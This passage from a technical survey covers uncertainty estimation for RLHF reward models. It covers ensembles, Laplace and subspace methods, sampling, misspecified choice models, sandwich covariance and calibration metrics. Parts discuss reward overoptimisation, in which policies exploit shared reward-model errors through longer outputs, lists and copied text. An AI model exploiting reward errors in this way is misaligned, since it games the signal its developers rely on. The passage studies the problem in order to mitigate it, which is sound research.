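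The ensemble also misses uncertainty in the direction that the data do inform. If all members train to convergence on the same 1,000 comparisons, they reach the same value of $w_1+w_2$ and give a typical response the same score, even if they see the data in different orders. But the posterior standard deviation of that score is 0.11, because people's votes are noisy. Training each member on a resampled dataset restores this part of the uncertainty.

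The other methods give different answers again:

| Method, with 1,000 comparisons | Length 3, quality 0 | Length 1.5, quality 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior with a standard normal prior | 2.12 | 0.11 |
| Ensemble, $s=1$, same data | 2.12 | 0 |
| Ensemble, $s=0.01$, same data | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ensemble, $s=0.01$, resampled data | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dropout of 30% of features, fitted weights 0.5 each | 0.98 | 0.69 |
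| Subspace built from the training path | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Markov chain run for long enough | 2.12 | 0.11 |

Dropout's figures would be the same with a million comparisons, because they depend only on the fitted weights and the dropout rate. The subspace method also fails, but because every training step moves the weights along $(1,1)$, so a subspace built from those steps leaves out the flat direction, along which $w_1-w_2$ changes. The problem is less extreme in a real network, because its gradients change direction as the weights move.

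Weight decay can remove an ensemble's spread completely. A penalty on the squared weights gives the loss in this example a single minimum, where $w_1=w_2$, so all members trained to convergence end up there, whatever their starting scale. One fix is to draw each member's starting weights from the prior, resample its data, and penalise its distance from its own starting weights instead of from zero. In the example, this gives 2.12 and 0.11, matching the posterior.

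Similar theory exists for networks so wide that training barely changes their features. In this limit, *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (2024) treats a trained ensemble as a Gaussian whose mean and variance come from averaging over the random starting weights. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) notes that ordinary ensembles lack a principled Bayesian justification, and modifies the members so that together they approximate the posterior's predictions. Reward models adapt their features during training, so these results apply to them only roughly.

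### Separate peaks and flat directions

A singular posterior can have several peaks as well as flat directions, and a method that handles one can fail on the other.

| Method | Separate peaks | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Can find several, but not in the right proportions | Spread depends on the starting weights |
| Adapters on one backbone | Only peaks that differ in the adapter weights | As above, for adapter weights only |
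| Linear heads on fixed features | None exist, because the loss is convex | As above, for head weights only |
| Dropout | No | No |
| Gaussian in a subspace | No | Only those inside the subspace |
| Langevin or Hamiltonian sampling | Rarely crosses from one to another | Yes, if the chain runs long enough |

Missing a peak is harmless if it differs from one already found only in the order of the neurons. Rügamer's sampler rarely moved between such peaks, and this did not make its predictions worse. But other peaks can represent different rewards. Suppose the posterior gives 90% probability to one rule for scoring responses and 10% to another, and training reaches each rule from half of its starting points. About half of the ensemble's members will follow each rule, however many members there are. Starting several Markov chains from separate training runs has the same problem unless the chains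 can cross between the peaks.

Flat directions make sampling slow. With 1,000 comparisons in the length-and-quality example, the posterior curves about 400 times more sharply along $w_1+w_2$ than along $w_1-w_2$. Langevin steps have to be small enough for the steep direction, so it takes roughly 4,000 of them to get one independent value of $w_1-w_2$. With 100,000 comparisons, it takes roughly 400,000 steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo needs only about 30 gradient steps with 1,000 comparisons and 300 with 100,000, because each trajectory keeps moving in one direction instead of wandering. A chain that is too short gives an error bar that is too narrow, and its scores may still look stable.

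### Early evidence on language reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether ensemble spread is useful for choosing which comparisons to label. They copied a pretrained language model, gave each copy a new, randomly initialized final layer, and trained the whole network on people's choices between summaries. Each copy was trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each one counted twice. The method could request 4,096 labels, each for the comparison rated most informative out of 16 random ones. Picking the comparison with the largest spread did no better than picking at random, and neither did two other selection rules.

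To find out why, they used a reward model trained on all the data as an artificial judge, so that the true preference probabilities were known. They compared the ensemble's spread on each pair with its error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, so by their calculation the spread explains at most 13% of the variation in error. The average predicted probabilities were still well calibrated, which shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee that the spread identifies the model's mistakes.

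Even exact error bars would not correlate perfectly with the errors, because a prediction with a wide error bar can be right by luck. If errors were Gaussian and the correct widths typically varied by a factor of about 1.5 between pairs, the correlation between the logarithms of width and error would be about 0.36. The low measured correlation is therefore weaker evidence against ensembles than it seems, though it helps explain why choosing pairs by spread brought no gain.

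Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They suggested that thousands of members might be enough. This seems doubtful, since adding members only makes the estimate of the same spread more precise. For Gaussian scores, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 50% with three members and about 11% with 42, so having too few members can explain little of the remaining problem.

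Shin and colleagues had better results on simulated control tasks, where choosing queries by ensemble disagreement outperformed the alternatives, including dropout. They found that different random seeds were enough to produce diverse rewards. This fits Gleave and Irving's explanation, because these networks, unlike the language models, had no shared pretraining to make them alike, but the tasks also differed in many other ways.

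### Ensembles and overoptimisation

An ensemble can be useful for optimisation even if its spread is a poor estimate of the posterior's width. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random initialisation of the head and the order of the examples. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

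In one experiment, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models were used to select the best of up to 12,500 responses by the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. All three rules improved the final true score over a single reward model, by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when labels were noisy. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimisation, but the lowest score and the variance penalty did not.

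In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model to prevent it completely. A penalty weight of 0.01 was enough, whereas a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. During training against reward models fitted to noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5 times when the language model optimised their average, but only by about 20% when the objective included a variance penalty. The spread therefore did rise on responses that exploited particular members, but these results cannot show how the ensemble behaves when every member makes the same mistake.

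Eisenstein and colleagues studied that problem. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point on both preference tasks. But when two models pretrained with different seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time.

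An ensemble of five models with different pretraining did better than one whose five models shared the same pretraining. The table shows summarisation results for the largest models when responses were chosen by average score. The win rate is the share of prompts for which a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
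| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

Ensembles still failed in some ways even when their members had different pretraining. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the source text. When the reward was factual accuracy, the language model wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. The ensemble did not prevent these changes, because its members rewarded the same features.

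Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. The length-and-quality example shows how this can happen. When the starting weights have scale 0.01, a worthless response of length 30 gets an average reward of 15 with a spread of only 0.2. The ensemble members all extrapolate in the same way, so penalizing their spread has almost no effect on the reward.

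### Shared errors

Pretraining can create such agreement even when the new head weights vary a lot. If the pretrained features already favour length, every member inherits this preference. If all members start with $w_1-w_2=0.6$, for example, then after training they all give a reward of 2.4 to the response with length 3 and quality 0, although the comparisons contain no evidence for that number. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines such inheritance in controlled training experiments. LoRA adapters make the members even more alike at the start, because developers normally set the factor $B$ to zero, so every adapter initially leaves the backbone unchanged.

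To see what this does to an error bar, write each member's error as a shared part with standard deviation $b$ plus an independent part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $K$ members has error variance

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{K},$$

but the spread between members reveals only $\sigma$. With $b=\sigma=1$ and five members, the average has a typical error of 1.10. An analyst who divides the spread by $\sqrt5$ would report 0.45. With 100 members, the reported figure falls to 0.10 while the true one falls only to 1.00.

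In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for language models that exactly optimise the ensemble's average reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. As the number of ensemble members $K$ grows, the true quality of the optimised model approaches that of a model optimised for the members' expected reward, and the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$. Averaging therefore removes the harm from independent errors if the expected reward is correct. It doesn't remove a bias that the members share, so the language model ends up optimising the biased reward. The $1/\sqrt K$ rate also leaves out a constant factor, which the bound allows to be about 22,000 when rewards lie between −5 and 5 and the penalty weight is 1. The paper doesn't test ensembles experimentally.

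### Cheaper versions

Sharing a backbone makes ensemble members more alike, which may reduce the ensemble's benefit. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone with three complete reward models, using a 6.7-billion-parameter model to provide the true score. Optimising against a single reward model produced the usual rise and fall in true score, and the paper reports that the three-headed model closed the gap. This is encouraging for a method that needs little more computation than one reward model, but because the true score also came from a model, the experiment could not reveal errors that all the heads share with that model.

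Some recent methods use only one model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles and repeated dropout passes are too computationally demanding during reinforcement learning, and trains one network to predict several quantiles of the reward. Quantiles describe how rewards vary among similar examples, so a wide interval between them may reflect noisy labels rather than limited knowledge.

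*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* trains one network to output a Beta distribution over the preference probability, given $N$ example comparisons in the prompt. With a uniform prior, the loss is lowest when the distribution's concentration is $2+N/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a training setting and a higher concentration means a narrower distribution. This ideal concentration depends on the number of examples, but not on their relevance to the new pair or the amount of training data. The trained network may depart from this ideal, but its training objective does not directly reward wider distributions on unfamiliar responses.

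### The 2026 subspace study

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* compared a subspace Gaussian with four other methods on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and mazes. The reward models were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each method began with eight labelled pairs of movement clips and then requested labels for 60 more, choosing each pair either at random or because its label should reveal the most about the weights. The labels came from the known task reward, and some were deliberately wrong.

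The study scored each method by how well it predicted held-out preferences throughout learning, using the normalised area under the log-likelihood curve. It did not convert these scores into a number of queries saved.

| Method | Gain from choosing queries instead of sampling at random | Lead of the subspace method when both choose queries |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace Gaussian | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
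| Ensemble of five | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Hamiltonian sampling of the last layer | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

The subspace method performed clearly better than three of the other methods and about as well as last-layer sampling. It took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for the Laplace approximation and 780 for last-layer sampling. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble, partly because it updates only once on each new label, while the other methods retrain on all the labels so far.

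The subspace method's uncertainty estimates contributed little to its lead over the other methods, since using them to choose queries barely improved on random sampling. The lead probably comes mostly from fitting a few dozen labels well in a restricted set of directions. The ensemble gained far more from choosing its queries, although it started from a lower level. On one task, with three random seeds, the subspace method had the lowest calibration error, and the ensemble had the best Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities.

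The Laplace result depends on the study's strong prior, which had a precision of 1,000, or a standard deviation of 0.03 per weight. In the length-and-quality example, that prior would give the long, worthless response an error bar of 0.07. The comparison is therefore better evidence about this setting than about Laplace approximations in general. The subspace method was also sensitive to its noise settings, and none of the methods predicted the choices of a mixed group of human annotators well. The study leaves open whether the approach would work for reward models as large as language models.

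### Choosing by budget and purpose

If only one training run is feasible, it makes sense to keep the features fixed and focus on uncertainty in the head. An analyst can then check a last-layer Gaussian approximation by running Hamiltonian sampling with an explicit prior. An ensemble of heads is a quick alternative if each head trains on resampled data, starts from weights drawn from that prior, and is penalised for moving away from its starting weights. Doubling the scale of the starting weights and retraining the heads shows which error bars depend on that scale. This test is harder to interpret for a whole network, because the starting scale also affects which features the network learns.

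Four or five full reward models are a reasonable choice for limiting overoptimisation if the budget allows. Coste and colleagues found a clear improvement from three members to four and little from four to five. Money for further models is probably better spent on ones with different pretraining than on ones that differ only in random seed. The developer has to centre each member's scores before comparing them, so that arbitrary constants don't inflate the spread.

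To choose which comparisons to label, a developer only needs uncertainties that are ranked correctly. Good evidence supports using a five-member ensemble for this with small networks trained from scratch. For language reward models, Gleave and Irving's negative result means that any selection method needs to be compared with random selection. A developer who suspects that the model confuses two features can simply request comparisons that separate them.

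## Allowing for a wrong model of human choice

Laplace approximations, ensembles and Markov chains are all meant to approximate a posterior that assumes the Bradley–Terry model is correct. If people choose in some other way, there may be no parameter value that gives the right distribution of data, and even the exact posterior can concentrate on a wrong answer. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) points out that most proofs that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the true scores assume that the data follow the model.

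### The pseudo-true parameter

Let $p_0$ be the distribution that generates the data. The pseudo-true parameter $\theta^*$ is the one whose predictions come closest to it:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_0\!\left[\log\frac{p_0(X)}{p(X\mid\theta)}\right],$$

where $\mathbb E_0$ is the average over data from $p_0$. If the model is correct, this is the true parameter. If not, the likelihood still favours $\theta^*$ in the long run, because the expected log-likelihood is highest there. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior gathers near the points that minimise this divergence.

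The posterior's shape came later, with Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*. For independent observations and a unique $\theta^*$, they proved that

$$\Big\|\,p(\theta\mid\mathcal D_n)-\mathcal N\big(\hat\theta_n,\;\tfrac1n J^{-1}\big)\Big\|_{TV}\to0,\qquad J=-\mathbb E_0\big[\nabla^2\log p(X\mid\theta^*)\big].$$

This is the regular theorem with $J$ in place of the Fisher information. The model no longer has to be correct, but it must still be locally identifiable, meaning that $J$ must have an inverse. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) lists the other conditions, which resemble those of the regular theorem. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* drops most of the smoothness conditions for models such as a linear head, but it keeps the requirement on the curvature.

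### Labellers who disagree

Suppose 10,000 people each compare the same two responses once. The reward difference is +2 for half of them and −1 for the other half, so the mean difference is 0.5. Each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own difference.

People in the first group choose the first response 88.1% of the time and people in the second group 26.9% of the time, so the pooled rate is 57.5%. A model with a single reward difference $d$ matches this rate when

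$$d^*=\log\frac{0.575}{0.425}=0.30 .$$

The standard error is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000\times0.244}=0.020$, and the 95% interval is about 0.26 to 0.34. Its width is right for the pooled choice rate, because about 95% of such intervals would contain 0.30 if a researcher repeated the survey many times with new people. But the mean reward difference of 0.5 is almost ten standard errors from 0.30.

More data make this worse. With 100 votes, a typical interval runs from −0.09 to 0.70 and includes the mean, but with 1,000 votes it runs from 0.18 to 0.43 and excludes it. A system that defers to people only while it is uncertain would stop deferring just as its interval narrowed around the wrong value.

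The gap arises because the logistic function flattens out, so strong preferences have less than proportional influence on the choice rate. The fitted difference can even have the opposite sign from the mean. If 30% of people have a difference of +5 and 70% have −1, the mean is +0.8, but the pooled rate is 48.6% and the fitted difference is −0.06. The mean may not be the right target, since it combines rewards that are each measured in units of that person's own noise. The developer has to choose a target, because otherwise the fitting procedure determines one by default.

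### The default target

With many responses to one prompt, the default is a voting rule. Suppose people compare every pair equally often and each response has its own free score. At the best fit the derivative of the expected log-likelihood with respect to each score is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{j\ne i}P(y_i\succ y_j)=\sum_{j\ne i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)\qquad\text{for every }i .$$

The left side measures how often response $i$ wins against the others, which is called its Borda count. Adding $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$ to both sides makes the right side the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher fitted reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the identity to Ernst Zermelo. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the version for crowds whose members differ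 in ways that aren't recorded in the model's inputs.

This explains why A ranked below B in Xing's earlier example, even though A narrowly beat both rivals. B's large lead over C gave B the highest Borda count. The ranking also depends on how often people label each pair. If they compare A with each rival ten times as often as they compare B with C, A ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

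*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) avoids this dependence by defining the target directly, as the set of scores whose differences come closest to the true log-odds, with equal weight on every pair. This definition gives the scores a stable meaning, but it doesn't settle which item should rank first. In Xing's example, B would still rank first.

An analyst who models the disagreement instead needs more than one vote per person, because a pooled rate of 57.5% fits a population that agrees on a difference of 0.30 just as well as one split between +2 and −1. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator that minimises an average loss can consistently recover how much reward differences vary between people. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices can't identify the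 mix of annotator types, which requires rankings of three or more responses. A richer model of choice can therefore replace a wrong answer with an undetermined one, as happened when Xing added attention and defaults.

### The sandwich formula

In the two-group example the posterior had the right width around the wrong target. The width can be wrong too. Across repeated datasets, the maximum-likelihood estimate varies around $\theta^*$ with approximate covariance

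$$\frac1n\,J^{-1}SJ^{-1},\qquad S=\mathbb E_0\big[\nabla\log p(X\mid\theta^*)\,\nabla\log p(X\mid\theta^*)^\top\big].$$

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because $S$ sits between two copies of $J^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $S=J$ and the sandwich covariance equals the posterior covariance, $J^{-1}/n$, but the two covariances can differ by any amount if the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model that assumes a variance of 1 when the true variance is $\sigma^2$. The 95% posterior interval for the mean then covers the true mean only 49% of the time if $\sigma=3$, and more than 99.9% of the time if $\sigma=0.5$.

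For a linear head, an analyst can compute both matrices from the fitted model. The first, $\hat J$, is the Bradley–Terry Hessian given earlier, without its prior term. The second replaces the weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ with $(1-p_i)^2$, where $p_i$ is again the probability that the model gave to the observed choice:

$$\hat S=\sum_i(1-p_i)^2\,\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top .$$

The covariance is $\hat J^{-1}\hat S\hat J^{-1}$, with no division by $n$ because both matrices are sums. If the model is right, the two sums agree on average. But suppose the model predicts a 98% win rate for a group of pairs, and people favour the predicted winner only 90% of the time. Each of those pairs adds a weight of 0.020 to $\hat J$ and, on average, 0.096 to $\hat S$.

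The sandwich does not capture uncertainty along flat directions. In the length-and-quality example, $J$ has no inverse. Adding a prior precision of 1 makes the calculation possible, but $\hat S$ is zero along the flat direction, so the standard deviation for the long, worthless response is 0.11, compared with 2.12 under the posterior. The sandwich measures how much the estimate would vary between datasets, and along a flat direction the prior fixes the estimate at the same value for every dataset.

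### Several labels from one person

Correlated labels probably do more damage to the width than the shape of the choice formula. Keep the two groups, but let 100 randomly chosen annotators supply the 10,000 votes, each judging 100 pairs that differ in the same respect. The fitted difference still tends to 0.30. Two votes from the same annotator now have a correlation of $\rho=0.38$, because they share that person's taste, and with $m$ votes per annotator the variance grows by the factor

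$$1+(m-1)\rho=1+99\times0.38\approx39 .$$

The standard error rises from 0.020 to 0.126, and the correct interval is about 0.05 to 0.55. An analyst who treated the votes as independent would report an interval that contained 0.30 only about a quarter of the time. Asking the same 100 people for more labels hardly helps, since the standard error can't fall below 0.125 without new people. (The wider interval happens to include the mean of 0.5. With enough annotators it would exclude it again.)

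The sandwich formula handles this if the analyst adds up the gradients within each annotator before forming the outer products:

$$\hat S=\sum_a G_aG_a^\top,\qquad G_a=\sum_{i\in a}(1-p_i)\,\Delta\phi_i .$$

This needs many annotators, because each one now counts as a single observation of $S$. The theory extends to correlated labels. Bochkina's (2022) review, *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, defines $S$ as the covariance of the whole sample's gradient, which includes correlations between labels. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) states its theorem generally enough to cover dependent observations.

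Bochkina describes two ways to apply the correction to a posterior. One replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centered at the maximum-likelihood estimate, with the sandwich covariance. The other raises the likelihood to a power $\eta<1$. In the example, $\eta=1/39$ gives the posterior the right width, as if there were about 260 independent votes. With many parameters, a single $\eta$ can't correct the width in every direction, because annotators may agree about one feature and disagree about another.

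### Modelling each labeller's reliability

People also differ in how carefully they judge. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone shares one reward function but that a person with characteristics $x$ applies it with their own scale $s(x)$:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(s(x)\,\theta^\top\Delta\phi\big),\qquad s(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma^\top\psi(x).$$

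A large $s$ means consistent choices, zero means guessing, and a negative value means a tendency to pick the worse response. The loss is convex in $\theta$ for fixed $\gamma$ and in $\gamma$ for fixed $\theta$, but not in both together, so the method alternates gradient steps between them. The paper proves that the estimates approach a Gaussian around the true values. The proof restores regularity with these assumptions:

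- The reward is linear in known features $\phi$, and the scale is linear in known characteristics of the labeller.
- The function $\psi_0$ is known and not zero everywhere. Otherwise, doubling $\theta$ and halving $\gamma$ would leave every probability unchanged.
- The compared pairs and the labellers vary enough in every direction for the information matrix to have an inverse.
- The reward and scale parameters interact only weakly, and the algorithm starts near the truth and runs long enough.

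The comparisons must also be independent and the model of choice correct. The reward's variance is then $\phi^\top\tilde I^{-1}\phi/n$, with

$$\tilde I=I_{\theta\theta}-I_{\theta\gamma}I_{\gamma\gamma}^{-1}I_{\gamma\theta}.$$

The subtracted term is the information about $\theta$ lost by having to estimate people's reliability, $\gamma$. If $\theta$ and $\gamma$ were single numbers with $I_{\theta\theta}=I_{\gamma\gamma}=1$ and $I_{\theta\gamma}=0.5$, estimating $\gamma$ would widen the error bar on $\theta$ by 15%. The correction assumes that the larger model is right, so it can't replace the sandwich estimator.

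Liu and colleagues simulated data from their own model, with three reward parameters and two scale parameters. Coverage of the 95% intervals was between 94.8% and 95.8% for the parameters. For the reward itself, coverage was as low as 91.7% with 200 comparisons and close to 95% with 600. Because the data fit the model's assumptions, these simulations test the mathematics and the algorithm, but not how well the method works when people choose in other ways.

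They also fitted the model to PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, using 2,048 frozen features from the language model OPT-1.3B. The estimated scale was 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, with an interval from 0.277 to 0.289. That interval looks too narrow. Even if all 42,306 comparisons had come from this age group, an interval this narrow would require typical reward gaps of about 3, but the two pairs of answers printed in the paper have estimated gaps of 0.02 and 1.55. The comparisons also aren't independent, since each person supplied about 28 on average.

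The intervals for reward differences may instead be too wide. The method adds the two rewards' variances, on the grounds that the answers came from different language models. But both rewards depend on the same estimated $\theta$, so their errors are correlated. Both printed intervals extend about 1.16 on either side of the estimate, and using the joint covariance might make them much narrower.

The paper's last experiment selected answers by the lower end of the reward's interval instead of the estimate. A larger reward model scored these answers higher than those selected by the estimate in 17 of 20 comparisons, mostly by no more than one or two percent. The paper gives no standard errors, and the 20 comparisons reuse the same prompts and answers.

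A deep reward model breaks most of the assumptions. Training changes the features, redundant weights make the information matrix singular, and a single pass through the data may stop far from the optimum. Freezing the features, as Liu and colleagues do, solves the first problem and removes the redundancy between layers. The information matrix can still be singular, for example if a feature depends only on the prompt.

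The assumption of one shared reward is harder to repair. When the model is applied to the two groups with differences of +2 and −1, and $x$ records the group, the estimated reward difference depends on which group's scale the analyst fixes at 1. Fixing the first group's scale gives a reward difference of 2 and a scale of −0.5 for the second group, which means that the second group tends to choose the response with the lower reward. Fixing the second group's scale gives a reward difference of −1. With 5,000 votes from each group, the intervals are 1.91 to 2.09 and −1.06 to −0.94. Both versions fit perfectly, so the data can't be used to choose between them. This conflict doesn't arise when people differ only in how carefully they choose, not in their values. In that case, even a plain Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses correctly, given unlimited and evenly spread comparisons.

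### Wrong models of behaviour over many steps

How wrong can a model of choice be before the learned reward becomes useless? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for learning from demonstrations, where an algorithm watches an agent act and infers its reward. Let $f$ be the model of behaviour that the algorithm assumes and $g$ the process that really produces the behaviour. If the true reward is $R^*$, the algorithm settles on some reward $R_H$ with

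$$f(R_H)=g(R^*).$$

The model tolerates the error if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^*$ for the purpose at hand. (The full definition also requires that $f$ can produce everything $g$ does, and that $f$ would be good enough if it were correct.)

The closest relative of Bradley–Terry is the Boltzmann model, in which an agent chooses actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value, and a temperature sets how noisy the choices are. Inference under this model still recovers the correct ranking of all policies if the assumed temperature is wrong, but not if the model is wrong in any other way. It still recovers the best policies if every action has a nonzero probability and the best actions are the most likely. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

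Small errors in other parameters can also cause large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the algorithm assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent uses 0.98. Potential shaping with 0.99 adds $0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward, which equals shaping with 0.98 plus an extra $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. Since $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large, the extra term can be much larger than the real reward. Skalse and Abate prove that, however small the difference between the two discount factors, the error can reach at least 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The same holds for a slightly wrong model of how the environment responds to actions.

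They also prove that for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can produce an error arbitrarily close to the maximum. The proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent. Someone who picks one of two options 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who picks it 49.9% of the time, yet their rewards rank the options in opposite orders. This makes the result less alarming in practice, because getting a very weak preference wrong does little harm by that person's own standards. The same reassurance doesn't apply to the results on discounting and dynamics.

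These theorems all describe the worst case with unlimited data. They concern demonstrations, so they don't transfer directly to comparisons of single responses, which involve no discounting. They are more relevant to reward models for long conversations or for agents that take many steps.

### Telling the errors apart

A reward estimate can be wrong because there are too few comparisons, because the comparisons leave some parameters undetermined, or because the model of choice is wrong. Only the first error shrinks with more data of the same kind:

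| Cause | Example | With 100 times the data | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Standard error of 0.020 after 10,000 independent votes | 0.002 | More votes from new people |
| Undetermined parameters | Standard deviation of 2.12 for the long, worthless response | 2.12 | Pairs that separate length from quality |
| Wrong model | Fitted difference of 0.30 when the mean is 0.50 | Still 0.30 | Repeated votes from identified people, and a model of how they differ |

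An exact posterior includes the first two but not the third. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar split for an agent that can't observe its whole environment and has an imperfect model of it. The paper's bound on the reward error has a statistical term, a term for the mismatch between model and environment, and a term for regularisation. More preference data directly reduce only the statistical term.

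## Testing the uncertainty estimates

An analyst can run the easier tests of an error bar on held-out comparisons, but the more demanding ones need a reward whose true value the analyst knows. A sensible order is:

1. Compare the predicted preference probabilities with people's actual choices.
2. Check that the upper and lower bounds hold, and that they are narrow enough to be useful.
3. Simulate votes from a known reward and count how often the intervals contain it.
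4. Repeat the count on responses that an optimiser has selected.

### Calibration of probabilities and bounds

To measure calibration, the analyst sorts held-out comparisons into bins by predicted probability. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the predictions and the observed choices,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar p_m\big|,$$

where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ comparisons, $\bar p_m$ is its average predicted probability that the first response wins, and $\bar y_m$ is the share in which it did win. Which response comes first is arbitrary, so *RewardUQ* enters every comparison in both orders.

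It also defines a calibration error for bounds. Each response has a reward interval $[\underline r,\overline r]$, and the lower bound on the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is $\underline p=\sigma(\underline r_1-\overline r_2)$. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) sorts comparisons by this lower bound and penalises it only where it exceeds the observed share:

$$\mathrm{EBCE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\bar{\underline p}_m-\bar y_m,\,0\big).$$

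Upper bounds give the same number, because the upper bound on one response's chance is one minus the lower bound on the other's.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 comparisons in three groups, and every reward has an interval of ±0.2, which lets the log-odds vary by ±0.4:

| Comparisons | Predicted chance that the favourite wins | Bounds | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.58 |
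| 300 | 0.75 | 0.67–0.82 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.80 |

The ECE is $0.5\times0.02+0.3\times0.05+0.2\times0.10=0.045$. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.018 on a test set of this size because of sampling noise, so only part of the 0.045 reflects miscalibration.

Only the last group's observed rate falls outside its bounds, by 0.06. Counting both orders gives 2,000 entries, of which 200 have a lower bound that is too high, so the EBCE is $0.1\times0.06=0.006$. The EBCE is this small even though the interval misses the observed rate by six percentage points in a fifth of the comparisons, so the individual bins are worth checking as well as the total.

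### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of putting error bars on a reward model:

| Method | What it trains | Source of the error bar |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 two-layer networks on frozen features | Spread across heads |
| Adapter ensemble | Eight rank-16 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | Spread across adapters |
| Dropout | A language model, by direct preference optimisation | Spread across 20 random masks |
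| Bayesian linear head | One linear head on frozen features | Laplace approximation |

The base models were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and dropout ran only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because they need more compute. The study trained each method on three datasets, UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). It then tested each method on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

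The confident-true rate (CT) is the share of all comparisons on which the two reward intervals don't overlap and the model is right, and the confident-false rate (CF) is the share on which they don't overlap and it is wrong. With $W$ for overall accuracy, the study combines them into a ranking score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CT}}{W+0.2\,(1-W)}-\frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-W)+0.2\,W}.$$

A model with 80% accuracy, a CT of 50% and a CF of 5% scores 0.46. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would be 0.40. A model with 90% accuracy that also reported no uncertainty would score 0.62, so a more accurate model can score higher without better uncertainty estimates.

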